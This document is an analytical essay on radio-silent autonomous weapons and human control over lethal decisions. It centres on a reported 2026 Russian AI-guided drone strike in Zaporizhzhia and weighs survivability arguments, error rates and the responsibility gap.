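# Radio-silent autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over lethal decisions

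## What is given up when a weapon stops transmitting

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human input. Most of the drones that have dominated the war in Ukraine instead have a pilot who watches a video feed and steers, or fly to coordinates loaded before launch. When a pilot steers by radio, an enemy can detect the signal and work out where it comes from. A silent weapon, which transmits no radio signal between launch and strike, is harder to find, and so are the people who launched it. But unless it has another channel, it cannot show anyone what it is about to hit or wait for approval. Critics object that killing without that approval leaves nobody properly answerable for the deaths. Those who favour autonomy reply that transmitting gets soldiers killed, and that humans can exercise their control before launch.

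### The strike of 6 July 2026

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. The regional governor first reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, according to prm.ua's same-day report, *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

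Seven weeks after the strike, the New York Times reported that no human had been piloting the drone. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) draws on drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The drones carried cameras but no antennas. According to the summary of the evidence in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside the drones, investigators found a small commercial computer made by Nvidia that sells for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said its contents were not encrypted, so they could examine the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code showing which kinds of object, including propane tanks, it had been trained to recognise and attack.

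The investigators infer from this that human operators chose the gas station and programmed the drone to fly there, but that the drone itself picked its exact target, "most likely" the propane tanks, once it was close.

Outside sources have confirmed only part of this account. Ukrainian air defence commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones had computers but no antennas. A drone that flies to preset coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, so the case for machine targeting depends on the computer and its software. Nvidia looked at the newspaper's photographs and agreed that they showed its Jetson Orin module, but this confirms only the hardware. The photographs were of two recovered drones that officials showed to reporters, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article. The only sources for the recognition code are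 Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side of the war. Even a complete copy of the code might show only what the drone could recognise, not what it had locked onto when it hit the wall. Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident by the time Gizmodo published *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

Earlier reports support the account. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported that Russia had begun large-scale use of an autonomous Molniya in the region, and Ukraine had already recovered similar wreckage, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. These reports also come from Ukraine, so they are consistent with the account but do little to confirm it independently. The account is probably right in outline, but there is real doubt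 about what happened in the final seconds.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the New York Times that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths slightly more broadly, as the first Russia is believed to have inflicted with no human in the loop. Both claims cover only Russian attacks, so neither means the strike was the first killing by an autonomous drone. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a one-off test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten small drones flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

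The Zaporizhzhia crash illustrates an unobserved strike, one that no human watches as it happens and from which no images come back. If the investigators are right, nobody on the Russian side saw the wall or the people near it, and nobody could have turned the drone away. The three people died because the drone failed to get round a building, an error that human pilots also make. Nothing in the reporting suggests that it mistook them for a target. Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming these test flights at pumps and propane tanks, along with military recruitment centres, so any wrong in choosing a civilian gas station was committed by whoever programmed the route.

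### How a transmission gives its sender away

A radio signal spreads out from its antenna, so anyone in range with a suitable receiver can pick it up. Encryption hides the content of a message but not the fact that someone is sending it. With the right antenna, a receiver can also measure the direction the signal comes from, which gives a line on a map. A second receiver elsewhere gives another line, and the sender is near the point where the two cross. Allied escorts in the Second World War hunted German submarines this way, since the submarines had to check in by radio.

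The same method is now used against drone crews. In *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield*, an article on how armoured units should manage their signals, US Army captain McGovern (2025) notes that Russian forces in Ukraine have used direction finding to identify drone control stations and then fired on them with artillery and other indirect weapons. Kramer likewise describes drone pilots as prime targets.

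A radio-controlled drone involves at least two transmitters. The pilot's station sends commands, which can expose the pilot, and the drone sends back video, which can expose the drone and warn people below. Removing the radio removes both exposures. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected—so Ukraine shot it down* (2026) describes the standard Molniya as needing an operator and a control link, both of which Ukrainian detectors and jammers can target, while the autonomous version gives them neither target. Zakharchenko adds that ordinary drone detectors may not give early warning of the new drones. This helps the attacker surprise the target, but it presumably harms civilians who depend on the warning, even if the machine chooses its targets perfectly.

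A weapon that stops transmitting can still be seen and shot down. Within days of the gas station strike becoming news, Ukrainian crews used interceptor drones to shoot down an autonomous Molniya over Zaporizhzhia, where electronic warfare had nothing to act on. McGovern similarly argues that satellites and drone cameras can find a tank whether or not it is transmitting, so a radio-silent unit still has to hide from view.

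Armed forces have long managed this trade-off through emission control, the practice of limiting or stopping transmissions to avoid being found. Radio silence is its strictest form. US Army doctrine, which McGovern quotes, defines emission control as "the selective and controlled use of electromagnetic, acoustic, or other emitters", with the aim of keeping command working while giving the enemy as little as possible to detect. Emission control has several levels, which commanders tighten or relax as the threat changes.

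McGovern writes that stricter limits on transmitting make it harder for leaders to direct movement, pass on guidance, coordinate changes and receive updates. Restricting the systems that track friendly vehicles also raises the risk of friendly fire. McGovern concludes that strict limits generally suit defence and logistics, but that in a combined-arms attack the benefits of staying in contact probably outweigh the danger from enemy electronic warfare. This suggests that silence is not always the prudent military choice. The judgement concerns armoured battalions, however, whose crews can see what is in front of them, and it would be a stretch to apply it directly to a small drone.

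McGovern describes a successful use of radio listening silence in a 1988 exercise in Germany, when the US 1st Cavalry Division moved 4,534 vehicles more than 150 kilometres in 42 hours. Each vehicle had a human crew who could stop it, and who could listen to the radio but not transmit. The move worked because the division had rehearsed it, and because military police and staff officers stood at the refuelling points and halts to direct traffic and pass on the few reports that mattered.

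A unit under radio silence, like that column, can still transmit in an emergency, though it will be heard, but the autonomous Molniya has no antenna to transmit with. Whoever chose that version of the drone decided that it would go without a radio link for the whole flight, and no commander could change that on the day.

### What travels in each direction

A datalink connects a weapon to its operator and carries different information in each direction. The weapon sends images, its position and condition, and any requests for approval. The operator sends steering commands, approvals or refusals, and orders to turn back. People often describe a weapon as either having a link or lacking one, which obscures the difference between losing one direction and losing both.

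For a human to approve a specific target, the weapon must first send an image of the possible target. A person looks at the image, perhaps checks it against other information, and sends back a decision. The weapon then acts on the decision or moves on. If the weapon does not send the image, the person can still transmit approval, but only for whatever the weapon happens to have found. If the decision cannot reach the weapon, the person can see the possible target but cannot affect what the weapon does.

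| Link that remains after launch | What a human can still do with it |
|---|---|
| Both directions | See the target, approve or refuse it, call the weapon back |
| From the weapon only | Watch the strike and keep the images, with no power to stop it |
| To the weapon only | Call the weapon back on news from elsewhere, without seeing what its camera sees |
| Neither | Nothing |

A radio-silent weapon transmits nothing by radio, but it can still receive signals, so a receive-only link for recall is at least conceivable. A fibre-optic cable can carry signals in both directions without radio, and Euromaidan Press reports that Russia is already testing one on the Molniya. A separate observer can sometimes supply the picture that the weapon doesn't send. The human loses the power to approve a specific target only where the weapon is silent and nothing else replaces its transmissions.

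Autonomy and radio silence are separate properties, and drones already in use or on trial can have one without the other. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported on a Russian drone, the MS001, that a Ukrainian general described as able to see, analyse, decide and strike without outside commands. It also sends back telemetry in real time, so a machine may choose its own targets while still transmitting. Other Russian drones have been gaining communication links. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, describes long-range attack drones with cameras and radio control pursuing moving targets behind Ukrainian lines. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) covers the use of mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to one another, for precision strikes on Kyiv. Munitions that fly to preset coordinates, by contrast, can operate in complete radio silence without choosing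 any targets themselves.

Russia has been adding transmitters to some drones in the same months that it was removing them from others. Even an attacker who shows little concern for the people below loses something when a drone sends no pictures, because its operators can't redirect it to a better target or learn from it whether it hit anything.

### Three reasons for taking the human out

Arguments for autonomous weapons tend to run together three different problems: jamming, exposure, and a shortage of human attention.

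Jamming is enemy interference that breaks the link. Russian electronic warfare has cut Ukrainian drones off from their control stations, as McGovern notes, and Ukraine has done the same to Russian drones with cheap equipment. A common response is what the industry calls "last mile" autonomy. A pilot still picks the target over the link, but software then holds the drone on it for the final stretch, so the attack can continue if jamming breaks the link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists this final approach among the functions that Ukrainian developers are building into add-on software, along with navigation and target recognition.

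A silent weapon has a working radio link, but the user leaves it off because transmitting would show the enemy where the weapon or its operator is.

Human attention can run short even when the radio link works and using it would put nobody in danger. A pilot can fly only so many drones, and a human who has to study each image may be too slow for the engagement.

Only a user who goes silent to avoid exposure chooses to give up a link that would otherwise have carried a human's judgement to the target. With jamming, the enemy takes the link away, and the user can decide only whether the weapon should then carry on, circle, return or crash harmlessly. With a shortage of attention, an army could in principle train more operators or launch fewer drones at a time. A user who goes silent to avoid exposure has judged that the danger of using a working link outweighs whatever the human on it would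 have contributed. That judgement may well be right, but it is fair to ask for the reasons behind it.

The distinction also helps readers notice when an argument switches from one problem to another. Evidence that jamming is severe does not show that a drone should stay radio-silent where no one is jamming it. Direction finding endangers pilots who control drones by radio, but that is no reason to automate a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

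Real weapons do not fit the scheme neatly, because one design decision can solve several problems. A drone with no antenna has no link to jam, emits no signal to trace and needs no pilot. Euromaidan Press presents the autonomous and fibre-optic Molniyas as part of an effort to neutralise Ukraine's advantage in electronic warfare, which suggests that resisting jamming mattered to the Russian designers at least as much as concealment. The Zaporizhzhia drones did not transmit, but it is less clear whether they were designed that way to avoid detection.

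### Launch, engagement and the loop

An attack with a guided weapon involves a launch decision, to send the weapon out, and an engagement decision, to strike a particular target at a particular time. For an ordinary artillery shell these are the same decision, because the gun crew picks the point of impact when it fires. They become separate when a weapon can travel for a while before selecting a target.

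The usual vocabulary describes where a human stands in relation to the engagement decision:

- *In the loop*: a human must approve each strike.
- *On the loop*: the weapon can strike without approval, but a human can watch and override it.
- *Off the loop*: after launch a human can do neither.

According to Small Wars Journal (2026), under current US concepts of operation AI may help detect, identify or rank targets, but a person makes the final decision to engage. This is in line with a Pentagon policy that requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

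A human on the loop needs the same two-way datalink as a human in the loop, even though being on the loop sounds like a compromise between full control and none. To override a strike sensibly, a person must see it coming, which requires images from the weapon, and must then get a command through. A silent weapon with no other channel therefore can't be supervised and is off the loop from the moment it is launched. A weapon that can only receive a recall order fits none of the three descriptions, since a human can override it but can't watch it. These terms were developed to describe who triggers a strike, so they are poorly suited to cases where the problem is whether anyone can see what the weapon is doing.

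The term "off the loop" also doesn't indicate how much people decided before launch, which varied greatly among the known cases. In the test near Bakhmut, people reportedly picked a stretch of front line and told the drones to destroy whatever they met there, which left most of the choice to the drones. The Zaporizhzhia drone was also off the loop, but on the investigators' reading, people had picked one gas station, and the drone's recognition code limited it to certain types of object, so people had made most of the choice before launch.

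This probably explains why two of the people Kramer interviewed described the same drone differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Minaiev is describing the decision to strike, while Kushnikov is describing the preparation that came before it. Neither is obviously wrong, though "preprogrammed" may suggest that the drone was more predictable than it was. A system trained to recognise tanks from thousands of example images derives its own rules for what counts as a tank, and no one can predict exactly how it will handle a scene that was not in its training.

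### Responsibility, accountability and liability

The words "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" are central to arguments about such weapons, but writers often use them interchangeably. Suppose a manager at a haulage firm skips a brake service to save money, the brakes fail, and the lorry kills a pedestrian. The manager is morally *responsible* because she knew the risk and took it, and people may fairly blame her. The driver did nothing wrong but is still *accountable*. He must explain and justify his driving to the police and an inquest, and could lose his licence if his explanation is inadequate. The firm is legally *liable* because the law makes employers pay for this kind of harm whether or not the directors knew about the brakes.

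In the simplest case, all three fall on one person, but they can also fall on three different parties or on nobody. For example, an officer may be to blame for an attack that no court ever examines, and a state may owe compensation for a death that was no individual's fault.

Cutting the link affects responsibility, liability and accountability differently. The people who chose the gas station in Zaporizhzhia are responsible for that choice if it was wrong, whether or not the drone had an antenna. Liability depends on the law covering those who launch, command or build a weapon, not on who was watching. Accountability suffers most directly. Small Wars Journal asks who made the decision, on what basis, and with what understanding of the risks. With a working two-way link, at least one person saw an image and gave an answer, and there may be a recording of both. In Zaporizhzhia, if Ukrainian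 officials are right, no operator saw the last part of the flight. What is publicly known about it comes from debris and from the memory of a cheap computer, which its owners had neglected to encrypt and people on the side under attack were able to read.

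## The case for weapons that do not transmit

Those who favour silent weapons usually start from what happens to soldiers who transmit. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Against a capable enemy, a radio transmission gives away whoever sends it, and the enemy then attacks them.
2. A human can approve a strike only if the weapon transmits a picture of the target and someone transmits an answer.
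3. Requiring approval for each strike therefore costs lives and missions that a weapon choosing its own targets would save.

Someone could accept all of this and still think that requiring human approval is worth the disadvantages. But proponents of radio-silent weapons can fairly object to any account that ignores those disadvantages.

### From quiet command posts to quiet drones

In Iraq and Afghanistan, American commanders could talk by radio all day and watch battles over live drone video because the insurgents had no long-range artillery guided by direction finding. *Command by intent can ensure command post survivability* (Kallberg and Hamilton, 2023) argues that this way of commanding now gets people killed, and points to the command posts that sensors found and artillery destroyed in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and later in Ukraine. It proposes that commanders explain in advance how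 the next 12 to 24 hours should go, then leave subordinate units to carry out the plan. Less radio traffic makes it harder for an enemy to tell the command post from any other unit.

Kallberg and Hamilton's example is Fallujah in 2004. The American corps commander could follow the army brigades on a digital tracking system, but the marines didn't have it and carried out their mission on the commander's intent alone. Kallberg and Hamilton admit that nobody can say what difference the tracker would have made. Also, nobody in Fallujah was hunting the corps by its signals. The case shows that troops can fight well without constant contact, but it doesn't show that radio silence saved anyone.

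An earlier C4ISRNET article by the same two writers, *A new mindset for the Army* (2019), borrowed the idea of "silent running" from submarines. A submarine hiding from sonar shuts down whatever it doesn't need and slows its propellers. An army can likewise switch off spare radios and generators, and transmit at the lowest power that works. The writers expected the enemy to detect ground forces anyway, and hoped only to make its picture of them less clear.

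TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* extends this reasoning from units made up of people to weapons. A radio-controlled drone often can't maintain strict emission control because it needs the link to do its job, so TWZ expects drones that pick their own targets to survive better. In Mind Matters' *Why we can’t just ban killer robots*, Robert Marks, an engineer who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, also cites the danger of control signals, but he thinks that humans should stay in the loop whenever possible.

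When a battalion headquarters stops transmitting, a company commander on the spot can still look at a building before anyone fires at it. Command by intent passes the decision to a different human, usually one with a better view, whereas a silent autonomous weapon passes it to software. Kallberg and Hamilton therefore make a good argument for radio silence, but it does little to support machine targeting, which they weren't discussing.

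In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Matthew Corbett, an officer at the institute Hamilton directed, has tried to apply commander's intent to machines. He imagines drones that jamming has cut off from their operators. Each falls back on tasks loaded before launch. It visits a list of areas in turn, scans for particular enemy systems and works out the coordinates of anything it recognises. It never fires, but flies back towards its operator until the link returns and then transmits its report. Corbett notes that lethal force without explicit human approval is still debated, and he does not argue for it.

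### How well the premises hold up

Armies hunt drone crews, and radio signals help them do it. McGovern describes Russian direction finding, and *Hiding in plain sight*, a 2023 opinion article in Air Force Times, gives a similar account. Ukraine also hunts drone crews. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Pulls Off First-of-Its-Kind Drone Assault Across Dnipro* reports that Ukrainian marines flew an explosive robot across the river and destroyed a Russian drone operators' position.

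These accounts do not include figures for how many operators have died because of their transmissions, or how many of those would have lived had their drones been silent. Both numbers still have to be inferred from how the tactic works. A destroyed position is not in itself evidence that a signal gave it away, because a reconnaissance drone can also spot a crew's position, or someone can follow a returning drone home.

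A radio-controlled drone must transmit to get human approval, but it can send much less data than continuous video requires. Atherton, in *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre on a Pentagon research programme that allowed at most 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, about the speed of a 1990s modem. Scharre thought this could carry a snapshot every other second. An enemy with the right receiver may still detect such a link, but it exposes the drone much less than continuous video would. A cable avoids radio altogether, and fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

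*The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, predicts that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." It argues that jamming already leads Ukrainian operators to launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes, and that future formations of machines will react faster than any staff officer. Neither is a reason to leave a working link switched off. The essay also suggests that a commander might let machines strike armoured vehicles in a corridor but require human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. A silent weapon with no other channel could not receive that confirmation, so the rule would have to become a ban on striking any target within that distance.

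### Whose survival

"Survivability" covers quite different things, and they don't carry the same moral weight.

A drone has no moral claim to survive. If the enemy shoots it down, its owner loses some money and perhaps the mission. Soldiers can die because a mission failed, but then their lives are what matters, and anyone who defends radio silence because it helps drones survive should say whose lives the drone would have saved and how.

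The argument from operator safety applies to short-range drones near a front line, and weakens as the operator moves back. TWZ notes that the pilot of a small radio-controlled drone must often be within a dozen miles of it, and usually much closer, which puts the pilot within reach of enemy artillery. A Predator pilot in Nevada does not face that risk, so switching off the link would not make the pilot safer.

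When a crewed aircraft or submarine launches the missile, more lives can depend on a single transmission. According to TWZ, a human can control the final attack of many cruise missiles only if an aircraft with a datalink stays within line of sight of the missile. That is usually the aircraft that launched it, so the crew can't leave right after firing. A submarine that raises an antenna above the water to guide a missile likewise risks everyone aboard. The survivability argument is probably strongest in these cases, and the case for not transmitting is stronger still because the targets are often warships or radars some way from any civilian.

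Proponents sometimes use "survivability" to mean the survival of the whole force. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold because there are too few soldiers. According to CSIS, Ukraine's armed forces regard removing soldiers from direct combat as an existential necessity, given how badly Russia outnumbers them. But the value of an army's survival depends on what it is fighting for, and a Russian general could make the same argument about Russian losses. Anyone who accepts the argument for Ukraine because Ukraine is defending itself is relying on the justice of Ukraine's war, which the survivability argument does not establish.

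### The duty to protect soldiers, and who bears the risk instead

Strawser's *Moral predators* (2010) expresses the concern for soldiers as the principle of unnecessary risk. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should not, other things being equal, expose that person to a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Under this principle, it is wrong to send a crewed aircraft if a drone can do the job as well. Strawser saw drones as extending a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe", as quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014).

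Strawser's principle seems to favour silent weapons if the radio link endangers the pilot and a drone without one would do the job as well. He was defending remotely piloted aircraft, however, which protect the pilot and keep the pilot's judgement. A silent autonomous weapon protects the operator by removing the person who might have noticed a bus pulling up beside the target, so it does the job as well only if it avoids the bus about as often as the pilot would have. The principle also applies only when the goal is good and forbids unjust means, so it can't settle by itself whether an army may make its soldiers safer by putting other people at greater risk.

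In 2009, after Israel's war in Gaza, two pairs of writers argued over whether a state should risk its soldiers' lives to protect the other side's civilians. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, had written that "a combatant is a citizen in uniform". As South Jerusalem's *Ghosts of Gaza* (2009) summarises their view, a state has no obvious reason to endanger these citizens to reduce harm to the other side's civilians, and militants who hide among civilians are responsible for what follows. This argument has force, especially for conscripts. A government owes its soldiers a good deal, and it fails them if it treats them as expendable because they wear a uniform.

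Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that putting "our" soldiers ahead of "their" civilians erodes the distinction between combatants and noncombatants. Kasher and Yadlin had also relied on the idea that a state owes more to civilians in territory it effectively controls. Margalit and Walzer answered that an attacking army never controls the ground it is attacking, or it would have no need to attack. They argued that if Israeli soldiers would have to accept extra risk to spare civilians in an Israeli kibbutz seized by Hezbollah, they must accept it for other civilians too. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* calls this the as-if thesis, which holds that a commander should weigh expected civilian harm as if the people in danger were the commander's fellow citizens.

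The as-if thesis gives a usable test for a silent weapon. If a commander would use the weapon against a target in an enemy town, but not against the same target in a captured town full of the commander's own people, then the commander believes that the lack of a radio link makes the weapon more dangerous to bystanders and is willing to let foreigners bear that danger. A commander who would use it in both towns may be wrong about the weapon but isn't treating anyone as second-class.

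All of this assumes that removing the human puts civilians at greater risk. Whether it does is the central question in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015). The paper argues that using autonomous weapons can be fair only if enemy civilians then face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force. It compares such a weapon to a dam above a flood-prone valley. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers still benefit if they are less likely to drown than before. On this view, it doesn't matter that soldiers gain more from the change than civilians do, as long as civilians gain too.

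Simpson and Müller add that the risk to civilians must be as low as is technologically feasible. A silent weapon could pass the first test and still fail this one. It might kill fewer bystanders than infantry and artillery would, but more than the same weapon would with a human supervising it over a link. If the link is feasible, leaving it off looks like a failure to take reasonable precautions. Proponents can answer that a link isn't feasible if it gets its user killed. That answer is hard to defend on Simpson and Müller's view, because they reject the idea that soldiers may raise the risk to the other side's civilians to reduce the risk to themselves.

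*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that putting fewer soldiers in combat may increase the risk to civilians and make wars harder to stop, because human suffering moves political will and people will therefore remain the target. This argument is speculative, and it would be an equally strong objection to remotely piloted drones.

### The precedent of mines and missiles

Proponents also reply that armed forces began using weapons that select their own targets decades ago. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) notes that the US military has already deployed weapons that carry out every step of an engagement autonomously. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux 2026), a US Army War College monograph, gives examples. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, sat on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo when it heard one. It ignored surface ships. The Tomahawk anti-ship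 missile of the 1980s flew towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon and then searched for it, with no human choosing the final target. Proponents argue that if these weapons were acceptable, a drone that finds its own target is an improvement on an old practice.

The Tomahawk anti-ship missile is a precedent for machine targeting but not for radio silence, because it searched with radar, which emits detectable radio waves. Missiles with passive infrared seekers, such as Storm Shadow, are a precedent for silence, because they compare a heat image of the scene with stored pictures, which requires no transmission. But TWZ explains that they escaped the moral scrutiny given to autonomous weapons because planners normally choose and load a single target, or a small set of alternates, before launch. The missile aborts if the scene doesn't match.

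CAPTOR comes closest to a silent weapon that selects its own targets, but it worked under very favourable conditions, because hardly anything else on or near the seabed sounds like a submarine. Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) makes a similar point about the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that can circle for up to nine hours and dive on radar transmitters. It behaves predictably because an operator has fixed its search area and the frequencies it will attack. Borsari expects machine targeting to remain mostly confined to such jobs, where military objects are easy to tell from civilian ones and few bystanders are nearby.

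In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian aircraft, the drones could recognise aircraft from training photographs and continue if jamming cut the link, according to the Federalist Society's *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges*. A bomber parked on a military airfield is easy to recognise, and misidentifying a target there carries fairly little risk. The article predicts that recognition will spread from aircraft to enemy combatants, and describes distinguishing them from civilians as a significant ethical and legal concern.

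Some of the history counts against the proponents. Deveraux describes a small American weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, that could hunt for vehicles over a wide area. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong things, especially as the search area or flight time grew. Land mines are the oldest weapons that wait and strike on their own, and Deveraux concedes that their victims are sometimes civilians. Simpson and Müller note that the Ottawa Treaty of 1997 reflected wide agreement not to use anti-personnel mines.

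Deveraux, who wants the US military to prepare for autonomous weapons, assumes that its first ones will stay far from friendly forces and civilians. That seems the right reading of the precedents, which make a decent case for using silent weapons against submarines, air defences and armour in open country. The same case doesn't cover a strike on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia by a drone that had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks.

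### What the success figures measure

Proponents can point to a CSIS estimate that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. CSIS describes this as making success three to four times more likely, which is right if the starting rate is 20 per cent; using the midpoint of each range, the improvement is fivefold. Units that once needed eight or nine drones for a target can often manage with one or two. Fewer flights should also mean that crews have to expose themselves less often, whether or not the drones transmit.

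The estimate covers only navigation. Drones fail less often because they no longer depend on a stable link, which jamming can break, or on a skilled pilot to steer them all the way to the target. CSIS says in the same study that decisions to engage "remain squarely in the human domain". A "success" means that the drone reached its target, and Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular point. The estimate therefore supports autonomy as a remedy for jamming, but it does not measure how often a machine would choose the right target. Since humans picked the targets for these drones, it also shows that much of the gain is available without handing that choice to a machine.

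### Why the argument depends on error rates

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the missing error rate. Suppose an army launches three groups of 100 drones. Pilots fly the first group by hand over a radio link that the enemy is jamming. The second group goes silent and chooses its own targets. In the third, a human approves each target over the link and software flies the final stretch. The hit rates are the midpoints of the CSIS ranges, and the error rates are made up.

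| Per 100 launches (invented) | Hits | Share on wrong targets | Wrongful strikes | Correct strikes | Wrongful per correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted by hand | 15 | 2% | 0.3 | 14.7 | about 0.02 |
| Silent, machine chooses | 75 | 8% | 6 | 69 | about 0.09 |
| Human approves, software flies | 75 | 2% | 1.5 | 73.5 | about 0.02 |

The silent drones make 20 times as many wrongful strikes as the hand-piloted ones. This is partly because they hit five times as often, which is what the army wanted. But they also choose targets less accurately, making a little over four times as many wrongful strikes for each correct one.

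Proponents can fairly reply that this leaves out the crews. To make the same 69 correct strikes by hand, pilots would need about 470 launches and would make about 1.4 wrongful strikes. Going silent thus avoids some 370 launches but adds 4.6 wrongful strikes. If each wrongful strike kills one civilian, and launching a silent drone is perfectly safe, silence saves lives overall only if hand-piloting kills more than about one crew member per hundred launches. *The Autonomous Battlefield* puts remotely controlled launches in Ukraine at an estimated 200,000 a month, so that rate would mean 2,000 dead crew members a month. That sounds too high, but the error rates used here are invented, and different ones would move the threshold a long way. The calculation also treats a soldier's death and a civilian's as equally bad. Margalit and Walzer would think this gives soldiers' lives too much weight,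 and Kasher and Yadlin perhaps too little.

If the silent drones' error rate were also 2 per cent, they would be no worse per correct strike than a human-approved drone, and much of the moral objection to the risk they impose would no longer apply. Below 2 per cent, the duty to protect civilians would favour using the silent drones. TWZ observes that human operators also make horrific errors and may even be less reliable, which could well be true of a frightened, exhausted pilot with a poor picture.

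The same drone can have different error rates in different armies because, as TWZ explains, its users can set how closely an object must match a target before the drone attacks. An army fighting for survival might accept a loose match to get more strikes, despite the greater risk of hitting the wrong target, while one under pressure to spare bystanders might require a close match.

Published error rates from combat are hard to find. In its main findings, CSIS reports that recognition software can lock on at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and at 2 kilometres in good conditions, but not how often it locks onto the wrong thing. Borsari cites a score of 65 per cent for the best object detector of the time on a popular benchmark. That score is several years old, and it measures mean average precision, which combines how many objects a program finds in a set of pictures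 with how many of its detections are right, so it can't be converted into a rate of wrongful strikes. Simpson and Müller found that specialists disagreed about whether robots would be safer for civilians than soldiers are, and that they mostly justified, or merely asserted, their best estimates.

Silent weapons will make it harder for an army to measure its error rate. Deveraux expects many of the strikes in a large coordinated attack by autonomous weapons to go unobserved, and commanders to struggle to assess the damage promptly. To measure the rate, the army would have to send something else to check what the weapons hit.

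## The objection that nobody can answer for an unobserved killing

Suppose a silent weapon killed no more bystanders than a piloted one. Many critics would still object to it, because they think nobody could properly answer for the people it did kill. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone must be answerable for each killing in war.
2. A person can answer for a killing only if they had control over it and knew enough about it.
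3. When a silent weapon selects its own target, nobody has that control or knowledge.
4. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Being answerable, like being accountable, means owing others an explanation. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone should be blameworthy for a harm but no person meets the conditions for blame.

### From a Mars vehicle to a surrendering column

The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. Matthias holds that people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. Someone who runs an ordinary machine usually meets these conditions, because the manual explains how it will behave. If a fault makes it behave differently, responsibility passes to the manufacturer.

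Matthias then imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. A sandstorm hides the ground, each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the loss. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself using what it has learned about the terrain since landing, and again it falls into a hole. The technician gave no bad command and the programmer wrote a sound program, but the vehicle acted on experience it gained after the programmer had finished. Matthias expected such cases to multiply, and thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines.

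In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war and concluded that armies should not use such machines. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong people. If it really makes its own choices, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander who sent it did not control its decision. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer, and he believes no machine ever will.

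Sparrow thought that requiring a human to approve each strike would avoid the problem only for a while. An enemy can jam or attack the link to the human, so a weapon that needs no supervision will survive better, and armies will want it.

*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, called for a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks at an early UN meeting on autonomous weapons, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) added that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation,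 is not really in control. Article 36's summary of their paper includes accurate information about the context and "a potential for timely intervention" among the requirements for control. If a radio-silent weapon has no other communication channel, nobody can intervene after launch.

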